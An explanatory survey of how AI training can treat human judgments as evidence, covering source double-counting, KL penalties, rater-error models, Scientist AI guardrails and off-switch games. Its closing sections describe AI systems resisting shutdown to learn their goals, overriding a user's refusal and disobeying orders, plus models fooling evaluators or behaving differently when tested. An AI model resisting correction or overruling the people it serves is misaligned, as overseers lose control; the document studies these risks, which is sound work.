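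*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measured the effect of repeated reports using false claims about invented people, whom the models could not already know about. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports attributed to different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Other models may do better, since *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) notes that results in this area depend on the model and the setting.

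Repetition is harder to spot when the wording changes. One medical trial may lead to several articles, and the later ones can add useful detail, so a model may be right to rate a claim as better supported after reading them. But it shouldn't count them as separate trials. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model identifies two reports as coming from the same trial and whether it then treats the second as independent confirmation.

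Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to train the problem away. Their prompts describe a yes-or-no question, each source's record of right and wrong measurements, and a series of reports. Each report states whether it contains a new observation or passes on an old one, so the correct probability can be calculated exactly. Ordinary training teaches a model to match that probability in individual examples. The researchers added two main requirements that link examples to one another:

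- adding a copy should leave the answer unchanged;
- adding a new observation should change the answer by the same amount, however many copies came before it.

They then passed one observation along eight times with no new evidence. After ordinary training, the answers of two models with about four billion parameters drifted by 1.0 and 1.1 units of log-odds. A drift of one unit turns 50% into 73%. After training with the added requirements, the drift was about 0.1, which turns 50% into 52% or 53%.

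A model could achieve this by ignoring all new reports, so Huang and colleagues also compared its responses to a copy and to a new observation that looked almost the same. After ordinary training, the difference between the models' two responses was only 3% and 7% of what it should have been. The new method raised this to 78% and 77%. But the prompts always labeled the copies, which real documents often don't do. Where the origin is known, it is simpler to remove the copies before they reach the model. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* mentions systems that keep only one report from each source.

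People can also count one opinion several times without noticing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot what she believes and gets back examples chosen to fit that belief. If she takes them for independent evidence, she becomes more certain but no closer to the truth. If she then gives her more confident opinion to the model as an input, that input partly reflects the model's own replies. Huang and colleagues simulated a similar loop, in which people repeat an AI's reports more often when it sounds confident. Their method reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, though real people may behave differently. The loop is another reason to collect people's judgments before they consult the AI.

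### Priors that fade

With a prior, the weight on a human judgment is explicit. Suppose a surgeon estimates that a new type of operation will take 6 hours on average. Her uncertainty about that average has a variance of 1, meaning that she could easily be off by an hour. Individual operations vary around the true average with a variance of 4, or about two hours either way. If both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the best estimate after n operations is

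w × (her estimate) + (1 − w) × (average of the n operations),

where

w = (1/1) / (1/1 + n/4) = 4 / (4 + n).

Each source of information is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Her precision stays at 1, while each operation adds another 0.25.

| Operations observed | Weight on the surgeon's estimate | Best estimate if operations average 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 hours |
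| 4 | 0.50 | 5.50 hours |
| 12 | 0.25 | 5.25 hours |
| 100 | 0.04 | 5.04 hours |

This is the right outcome because her estimate and the records are evidence about the same number, and after 100 operations the records are much better evidence. Her judgment was useful earlier, when there was little other evidence.

How quickly the expert's estimate loses influence depends on how certain she says she is. If she gave it a variance of 0.01, claiming to know the average to within about six minutes, it would still have a weight of 0.8 after 100 operations. An overconfident expert's estimate can therefore outweigh the data for a long time. If developers have records of similar estimates, they can set the variance from her past errors instead of her stated certainty.

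A prior also fades only for quantities that the data measure. A hundred operations show the average length, but they don't measure the effect of the scar tissue that the surgeon has just noticed in the next patient. Her observation is private information and should enter as a new judgment about that case. A system that keeps only her prior about the average will lose that information.

Language models that read a prior in a prompt seem to follow a cruder rule. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gave models a description of a task along with n examples, and stated the probability p that the description was relevant. In one version, a description known to be relevant would be worth 36 examples, so its weight would be 36/(36 + n). When p is 50%, an ideal reasoner would also use the examples to work out whether the description applies. GPT-6 Sol and two open models instead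 came close to giving the description a weight of

p × 36 / (36 + n),

which is 0.5 before any examples and 0.25 after 36 of them. This weight fades, but it is the same whether the examples confirm the description or contradict it. A good human judgment would get too little weight under this rule, and a bad one too much.

### Penalties that do not fade

Developers often keep a model close to human behavior in another way, which looks like a prior but works differently. They train it to maximize

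average reward − β × KL(model's policy, human policy).

A *policy* gives the probability of each action, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets the price of departing from what people do. The best policy is

π(action) ∝ π_human(action) × exp(reward(action) / β).

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but B earns 1 point more. If β is 0.5, the odds of choosing B rise from 1/9 to e²/9, or about 0.82, so the model chooses B 45% of the time. It would still do so even if a million more observations confirmed that the difference is exactly 1 point. If β is 0.1, the model chooses B 99.96% of the time. If people never take an action, the model gives it zero probability whatever its reward.

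Bayes' rule has nearly the same form. It multiplies a prior by the exponential of the log-likelihood, a measure of how well each hypothesis fits the data. But the log-likelihood is a sum over all observations, so the gap between a good hypothesis and a bad one keeps growing as data accumulate. Reward divided by β doesn't grow with more data, so developers would have to lower β as the data came in for the penalty to fade like a prior.

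A fixed penalty makes sense when more data won't correct the errors in the reward. RLHF commonly penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, which was trained on human writing, because a reward model can be confidently wrong about unusual outputs. If the reward is accurate, the same penalty keeps the model repeating human mistakes that the data have already exposed.

The formula also suggests one way sycophancy could arise. Guo and colleagues point out that if training gives a reward R for agreeing with a suggestion, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by exp(R/β), whether the suggestion comes from a professor or a dog. This is on top of any effect the suggestion already had. When they rewarded a small artificial model equally for following an informative source and a useless one, it learned to follow both, though it still followed the informative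 one more. They could not check whether this happened in the language models they tested, because they lacked the training records.

### Go and Diplomacy

Two board games show when pulling an AI toward human behavior helps. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which first learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

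In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, starting from random play with only the rules. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better design than that version, so the score exaggerates the benefit of dropping the human data. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human moves. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day.

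The result was different in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players move simultaneously, compete to control Europe and need each other's help to get far. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) at Meta trained an agent entirely by self-play. The agent was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but in the full game it developed a style of play that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

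The researchers' next agent, Diplodocus, used the fixed-penalty formula to stay near a policy learned from human games. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of it both had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero, which also negotiates in English, was kept near human play in a similar way. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the average of the human players.

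In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the rules decide who has won. A perfect strategy does at least as well against any opponent as it would against a perfect one, so a program doesn't need to know how people usually play. Self-play provides as many outcome labels as the program can use, and these labels measure exactly what its developers care about. Human games are therefore only early evidence about which moves are good, and better evidence from self-play soon replaces them.

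In Diplomacy, whether a move is good depends on what the other players will do. Supporting a neighbor's attack helps if she will return the favor, but self-play only shows whether a copy of the agent would, however many games it plays. Records of human games contain information that self-play can't supply, so their influence should not fade as self-play continues. If the agent could play a million games with people, those games could replace the records, and the anchor could fade like any other prior.

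Even in Diplomacy, a strong anchor makes the agent copy people's weak moves along with their conventions. Diplodocus's designers therefore used a range of anchor strengths instead of a single β. The agent allowed for other players who stayed close to human habits, but chose its own moves using anchor strengths from the weak end of the range.

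## If human judgments are only evidence, what plays the part of the truth?

The combiners in the mammogram and forecasting studies learned how much to trust people by checking their judgments against biopsy results and actual events. No comparable test can show whether a chatbot should have refused a request or whether a proposed law is fair. Some safety questions do get an answer eventually, but developers can't wait for enough disasters to learn from. The central objection to the input design is that without outcome labels, developers can't learn how much weight human judgments deserve, and they may end up treating those judgments as the right answers, as the target design does.

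The usual answer is to treat the truth as a latent variable and infer the value that best explains people's judgments. The result can only be as good as the assumptions about how people err.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The classic method comes from medicine. Several doctors may record different answers to the same question about a patient, and nobody knows which answer is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. For one case, the model gives

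P(truth is c | ratings) ∝ p(c) × e₁(k₁ | c) × e₂(k₂ | c) × …

Here p(c) is the share of all cases whose true answer is c, and e₁(k₁ | c) is the probability that rater 1 gives the answer she gave, k₁, when the truth is c. Nobody knows these error rates or the true answers at the start, so the method estimates them in turn. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation of a modern software version, describes the two alternating calculations, which are steps 2 and 3 below:

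1. Start with a guess at the true answers, such as the share of raters who chose each one.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each rater's error rates and how common each answer is.
3. Use those figures and the formula above to recalculate the probability of each answer in every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 lets one good rater outweigh two poor ones. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. A rater who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time say no. The "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each "no" multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The final odds of yes are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance, whereas a majority vote would give "no".

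The raters' accuracies can be calculated from how often they agree. If the three raters err independently, the best one agrees with each of the others in 58% of cases (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and the other two agree with each other in 52%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If errors are also equally common for both answers, each of these numbers is the product of two raters' skills, where a rater's skill is twice her accuracy minus 1. The best rater's skill squared is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, so her skill is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%.

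But −0.8 squared is also 0.64. The ratings fit equally well if the three raters are right only 10%, 40% and 40% of the time and every correct answer is the reverse of the method's answer. Developers reject this solution because they assume that people are right more often than not, which the ratings don't show.

### When raters share a misconception

The method estimates accuracy from agreement, which works only if raters have no other reason to agree. Suppose the two weaker raters learned from the same misleading guide and now always give the same answer, which is still right 60% of the time. Each still agrees with the best rater in 58% of cases. The same calculation then gives the best rater an accuracy of 58% and the other two 100%.

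When the stronger rater says yes and the two weaker raters say no, the method treats no as certain. The weaker raters' shared answer should count only once, which would make the odds 6 to 1 in favor of yes. A partly shared misconception also causes large errors. If the two weaker raters agreed in 76% of cases, the method would estimate their accuracy at 86% and the stronger rater's at 61%.

More ratings from the same three people would not help, because the wrong explanation fits their ratings perfectly. A sample of cases with known answers would expose the mistake, but the method was meant to replace such outcome labels. Developers could also have the model account for shared errors, if they know which raters are likely to make them.

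On questions of value, such as whether a joke is offensive, a rater who often disagrees with the others may be correctly applying a different standard. The model allows only one right answer per case, so it counts her disagreements as errors.

### Recording claims separately from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating nearly everything people write as evidence about a hidden truth. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns what people would say. The proposed three-stage system, Scientist AI, would record "someone said x" separately from "x" and infer whether x is true.

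The first is *contextualization*, which turns raw sources into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a claim, stored with its source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society states on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record would include only the fact that the society made this claim in 2025. Whether the claim is true remains a hidden variable, and the probability that it is true should be very low because it conflicts with most of the other data.

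Next, a *predictor* learns to estimate the probability of any statement given any context. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting prior and all the records. For every recorded claim x, the system must include the truth of x among the hidden variables it considers when explaining why someone made the claim. A second component, the *explainer*, suggests other hidden variables that might matter.

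Finally, ordinary software uses the predictor as a *guardrail* to decide which answers to release. The predictor estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the software withholds the answer.

A claim can count as evidence without setting the standard. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of claiming that its food supplement prevents colds if it does, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The claim multiplies the odds that the supplement works by only 1.06. If a careful trial has an 80% chance of showing a benefit when there is one and a 5% chance when there isn't, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16.

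This is more flexible than a fixed table of each rater's errors, because the explanation of why someone made a claim can include motives and copying. Bengio and colleagues expect the truth of a claim to be a useful hidden variable because one fact can explain what many people say in many places. But a popular myth can also explain why many people say the same thing. To tell the fact from the myth, the system needs evidence that the myth can't explain, such as a measurement.

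### What the Scientist AI argument establishes

The posterior takes the place of the truth in this design, but it is only the best conclusion from the prior and the data. If everyone who writes about a hazard underestimates it and no measurement contradicts them, the posterior probability of harm will be too low. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard.

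In their accuracy argument, they assume that training brings the predictor close to the posterior. The predictor will then rarely be confident where the posterior is not. The proof takes only a few lines because this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

The main theorem is about safety. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. At every point in training,

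probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

The bound follows easily from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers, and so gives no direct advantage to predictors that steer events. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a mental health chatbot can do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors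 made any given error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers present the number only as an illustration. But independence fails when raters share a misconception. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattering a lonely user is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had that belief, R would be at least 1%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that their argument for a small R can fail if harmful errors barely change the training loss.

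Nobody has yet built the step that separates claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues list what it must do but give no algorithm for it, and designers will face difficult choices about what counts as a fact. The paper's examples of verified facts include "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion from many observations, and it allows designers to treat some scientific statements as facts. These decisions serve much of the purpose of outcome labels. The predictor will treat a false statement as certain if designers mark it as a fact, but if they mark very little as fact, the system will have little to check everyone's claims against.

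The predictor might also learn to answer "is x true?" by predicting what people would say about x. The researchers consider this problem only partly solved, and the impossibility theorem on honest answers suggests that good training feedback alone can't solve it.

### Contested moral claims

Philosophers disagree about whether moral statements can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking a side by recording such statements as claims that people made. It is either true or false that a particular person said "torture is wrong", even if the statement itself is neither. Similarly, "red is the best color" becomes a record that someone said it or prefers red. If moral questions do have true answers, the researchers do not guarantee that the system will find them.

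This limit is sensible, but it doesn't answer the missing-label objection for questions of value. Scientist AI could estimate how many people would call a policy unfair, and why, but it couldn't check whether the policy is unfair. Even its guardrail needs people to specify which outcomes count as harm. Whether people's judgments can settle such questions is a separate issue. But what a particular person values is arguably a fact about her, which an AI might be able to infer.

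### Modeling what an evaluator believes

In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that treats this approval as correct learns that hovering in front of balls is good. Lang and Forré propose applying the approval to what the evaluator believed she saw, a successful grasp.

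In their model, people judge behavior by its features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. An evaluator's score is

score = sum over features of (amount she believes is present) × (value she places on it).

The true value of the behavior by her own standards is the same sum with the actual amounts. Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, in which an engineer scores two programs:

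| Program | Works | Has a security flaw | She notices the flaw | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | −3 |

If developers assume she notices everything, the two programs have the same features, and the best estimate of their value is the average score, 1. The system would learn that working programs with security flaws are mildly good. If developers know what she noticed, they can infer from program A that she values working code at 5, and from program B that she values a flaw at −8. Program A is therefore worth −3 by her own standards, although she gave it a 5.

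Developers could not have recovered her values from program A alone. She would never have reacted to a flaw, so her scores would fit any value she might place on flaws. Lang and Forré point out that a system could then even reward security flaws.

They also prove that recovery is possible if the actual features of everything the AI might do can be written as weighted sums of the features that the evaluator believed she saw in the examples. The true value of each behavior is then the same weighted sum of her scores. For instance, program A's actual features are the ones she believed she saw in program B, so A's true value is the score she gave B. In practice, she needs to notice each kind of thing she cares about only some of the time.

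Knowledge about a child's values can fill some gaps. In another example, developers want to learn which of four story features she likes. They normally need scores for at least four suitable stories, but three can be enough if they already know that the values she places on scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites.

The hard part is knowing what the evaluator believed. Under the theory, developers can use a richer model than the true one, provided it can represent her actual values and feedback and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest taking the actual features from a capable AI's internal representations. For the believed features, developers might prompt the same AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it.

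They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments. An AI prompted to think like a person might change what it says but still represent the flaw that the engineer missed. The calculation would then treat programs A and B as the same again. It would be simpler for the engineer to list the flaws she noticed along with her score. Her list might be incomplete, but it would have distinguished the two programs here.

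### Can behavior separate values from errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI cannot learn both a person's values and her errors by observing her, no matter for how long, without further assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her values, and a *planner* p, which turns values into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behavior is then

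π = p(R).

Even if an AI knew what she would do in every possible situation, it would know only her behavior, π. For any values R, some planner produces π, because a planner can ignore R and output π anyway. Similarly, if two numbers multiply to 12, they could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

Take a rater who approves answers with convincing but invented citations and rejects answers with obviously invented ones. All of these explanations fit:

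| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Real sources | Sensibly, but convincing fakes fool her |
| Exactly what she approves | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that have nothing to do with values |
| The opposite of what she approves | As badly as possible |

An AI that picks the wrong explanation can do great harm by her real standards. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that the AI can't avoid this risk by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there are values that fit her behavior under which its result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

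### The appeal to simplicity

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same preference would rule out the last three explanations in the table, which look contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running the planner on the values generates the behavior, so every explanation that fits contains a full description of that behavior. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest such description. The contrived explanations are only slightly longer than it, so they are among the simplest that fit. If her behavior takes a million lines of code to describe, adding "she does this whatever her values are" might take ten more.

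Simplicity can't even rule out the exact opposite of her real values. For any planner p, define another planner by p′(R) = p(−R). Then

p′(−R) = p(R) = π.

The program produces the same behavior with reversed values, and it is longer by little more than two minus signs. The reversed solution for the three raters is similar.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and seemed to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values would have to separate this effect from what she really thinks the chocolate is worth. The conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, because simplicity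 would give no reason to choose the sensible explanation even if it were as short as the others.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. The sensible explanation would be the shortest in a language that had a one-word command for it, but the answer would then be built into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the objection and limit their result to languages in which simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of something, take little code.

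The result also matters for Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues suggest giving it a prior that favors short descriptions. Such a prior can work well on factual questions because rival explanations usually predict different measurements. But rival accounts of a person's values can predict exactly the same behavior, and then neither the behavior nor the prior distinguishes between them.

### Assumptions that would be enough

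Every day, people judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which the two call *normative assumptions*, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Their theorem shows that an AI can't learn human values from observation alone, but it leaves open that an AI could learn them by using such assumptions too.

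Economists have often assumed that people choose what they prefer. Choices would then largely reveal preferences, but this assumption implies that someone who fails at something wanted to fail. A weaker assumption is that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. Reward models rely on this assumption through the Bradley–Terry formula, so if convincing fake citations repeatedly fool a rater, the model will score those citations as if she liked them. Other researchers have assumed particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated them together with people's preferences. This works only if people have the biases the researchers assumed.

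A person can also say that she was fooled. Speech is behavior too, so the theorem still applies, and her statement helps only if the AI assumes that people usually mean what they say about their mistakes. This is a mild assumption, like assuming that raters are right more often than not. Language models are trained on a lot of text in which people explain one another's wants and mistakes, so they have probably learned many of the assumptions people share. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which judgments of what is rational differed between cultures, and in which some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

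A more practical assumption is that people make the same errors when their goals are unknown as when their goals are known. Suppose a company pays raters only to spot invented citations, and they miss 70% of the convincing ones. The same raters then judge answers for overall quality. They approve every good answer with real citations, and 70% of equally good answers with convincing fakes. If they miss as many fakes as before, they must be rejecting every fake they notice, so they care a lot about real sources. If they approved 85%, they would be accepting half of the fakes they notice, which would suggest they care less. Without the assumption, an approval rate of 70% could just as well come from raters who notice every fake and usually don't mind.

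This approach uses outcome labels for a factual question, whether a citation is real, to interpret judgments about quality, which has no such labels. Developers can't directly check whether the error rate on citations carries over to quality, but they can test whether error rates carry over between tasks that both have known answers, such as spotting invented citations in medicine and in law.

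## Does a system that treats human judgments as evidence still let people overrule it?

An AI that infers people's values well might still carry on after they tell it to stop. Whether it should stop depends partly on the role their judgments play. Coyne distinguishes three roles for the people who rate a language model's answers. In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. In the *evidence* role, they help to establish a fact. In the *authority* role, they settle a question because they have the standing to do so.

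| Role | Example | If the designers disagree with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | They can overrule them freely |
| Evidence | Is this medication dose correct? | They should take the ratings into account, but other evidence can outweigh them |
| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | They have a reason to comply anyway |

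The last example does involve a fact, but Coyne argues that the public should have binding input on whether a chatbot takes a stance on it.

Treating human judgments as evidence doesn't by itself give people the authority to overrule a system, and neither does using them as a training target. A training target suits labels that stand in for the designers' preferences, while judgments treated as evidence are better used as inputs. A model trained on a public panel's decisions will imitate the panel, but the panel has no say in new cases. If the panel's decisions are inputs, the system can give other inputs more weight. The panel has authority only if someone adopts a rule that its decisions are binding.

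One person can have two of these roles. A jury's verdict binds people partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because their members are chosen at random. But Coyne points out that the roles of authority and extension are incompatible, because a company can't give raters an independent say and also remove them for disagreeing with its staff.

### Can people be wrong about their own values?

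In the online discussion of the DeepMind fact-checking study, Bridgers defended the view that people are by definition the source of information about human values. She accepted that people can misjudge their values when they are rushed or lack expertise. But she argued that an action nobody would endorse even under the best conditions isn't in line with human values.

A commenter doubted that better conditions would settle such questions. People's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames the arguments, and some people may consider their snap judgments part of being human. The commenter also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough model could predict its decisions, and the committee wouldn't need to meet if those predictions were accurate.

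Bridgers replied by asking how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. She said people would have to keep checking it, because values change and a model might behave differently once in use. She agreed that developers could ask people for less input if the checks went well.

The committee could check this by deciding a random sample of cases without seeing the model's predictions. If its decisions matched the predictions in all 100 cases sampled, developers could be 95% confident that the model was wrong in less than about 3% of such cases. That would be good evidence about routine decisions, but not about rare and important ones, or about a model that can tell when people are testing it.

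The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one, which is doubtful. An AI that searches for proposals a predicted committee would approve may find misleading ones, just as a model trained against a reward model finds answers that people wrongly rate highly.

Even a perfect prediction would replace the committee only as a source of information, not as an authority.

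### Why an uncertain machine would ask

A system that treats human judgments only as evidence can still have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple model. A machine whose only aim is to benefit a person is considering an action, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

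In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. By its estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, she has a 60% chance of saying yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. The extra 8 points come from the bad bookings she prevents.

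If the assistant is more confident, it gains less by asking. When it thinks the value is between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

So far, Alice always knows what she wants and says so. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. Let G be the chance that the hotel is good times its average benefit in that case, and L the chance that it is bad times its average harm. Then

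value of booking without asking = G − L,

value of asking = (1 − ε)G − εL.

Asking is better only if ε is less than L / (G + L).

| Assistant's range for the hotel's value | Booking without asking | Asking, if Alice is never wrong | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Unless Alice is perfectly reliable, a sufficiently confident assistant does better, by its own estimate, if it doesn't ask her. The pattern is the same in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' more forgiving model, in which people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly confident about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

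Designers could make a machine ask people more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Hearing a refusal and booking anyway

Neth also distinguishes learning someone's opinion from deferring to it. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 points, Alice is wrong 2% of the time, and she says no. By Bayes' rule, there is an 84% chance that she would be worse off with the hotel. Booking it would do her 5 points of harm on average if she is right and 45 points of good on average if she is wrong, so booking is still worth about 2.8 points on average. An assistant that treats her refusal as evidence will therefore book the hotel over her objection.

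This may be the right decision if the assistant's beliefs are reasonable, but people want an off switch mainly in case a machine's beliefs are not. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. As Neth argues, they now have to specify the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

A machine that knows something the person doesn't may also have good reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has some code that might delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

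| Value of running the code | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one, because running the code is worth an average of −1 with the old version and 2 with the new. The overall average is then 1. The AI can raise this to 1.75 by running old code without asking and asking only about new code.

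But the AI doesn't need this freedom if it can tell her which code it has. She can then run the code only when the versions match, which gives an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an AI can pass on everything it has observed, a fully rational person can make every decision without any loss. In practice, people may not be able to absorb or check everything a more capable system knows. Giving the person more information, but not all of it, sometimes even makes the AI defer *less* under the best policy.

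### Obeying orders or inferring wishes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a single decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person wants. They measure its *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*:

advantage = average value of what the robot does − average value of what the person ordered.

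A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person's own decisions. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person, acting on its best estimate of her preferences, does at least as well on average as an obedient one. The best robot obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. If 80% of her orders are the best available, the robot will follow those and disobey the other 20% once it has learned her preferences.

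The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying. But her mistakes also make her orders weaker evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to learn when to disobey.

All of this assumes that the robot's model of the person's preferences is correct. Suppose a passenger tells her self-driving car to take the coast road, but its model of her preferences includes only travel time and fuel, not scenery. Her order looks like a mistake, so the car may overrule her. In simulations, robots whose models left out things that people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed.

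Some errors in the model do no harm. The robot in these simulations chose the preferences that made the person's orders most probable, assuming that

P(order) ∝ exp(value of the order / β),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's β is twice the true one, its estimates of all the values double, but their ranking doesn't change, so neither do its actions. A robot that also uses prior beliefs about her preferences loses this protection, because β then determines how much her orders count against those beliefs.

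Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect factors missing from the robot's model. If the model is complete, the robot should nearly always find preferences that would make a given order the best choice. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it can find such preferences. If it often can't, it keeps obeying. It thus treats orders it can't explain as a reason to doubt its model instead of the person. In the simulations, this rule helped when factors were missing and didn't hurt performance in the long run when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

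### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, objects that uncertainty gives a machine only a temporary reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the argument with an AI that thinks three goals are equally likely to be the right one. The AI starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or the third.

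Suppose the AI doesn't know which of two goals is right. It would score 100 points by pursuing the right one, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by compromising. If it lets the programmers switch it off, they will go on to achieve 60 points, as measured by whichever goal is right. Among these options, the AI prefers to be switched off. But it could score nearly 100 by preventing the shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal.

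Even before it finishes learning, an AI has a reason to resist being switched off if it can foresee that it will learn the answer later.

The AI defers to people only because it expects them to act on the right goal, and if they do, their behavior is evidence of what that goal is. If designers made the AI believe that it couldn't learn the goal by watching people, it would therefore have no reason to defer.

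People may have little reason to regret an AI's resistance if it ends up with the right goal, but its method of learning could lead it to the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a deliberately absurd example, in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI cares what people think only about the color, so once it learns that the answer is red, it has no further use for their opinions.

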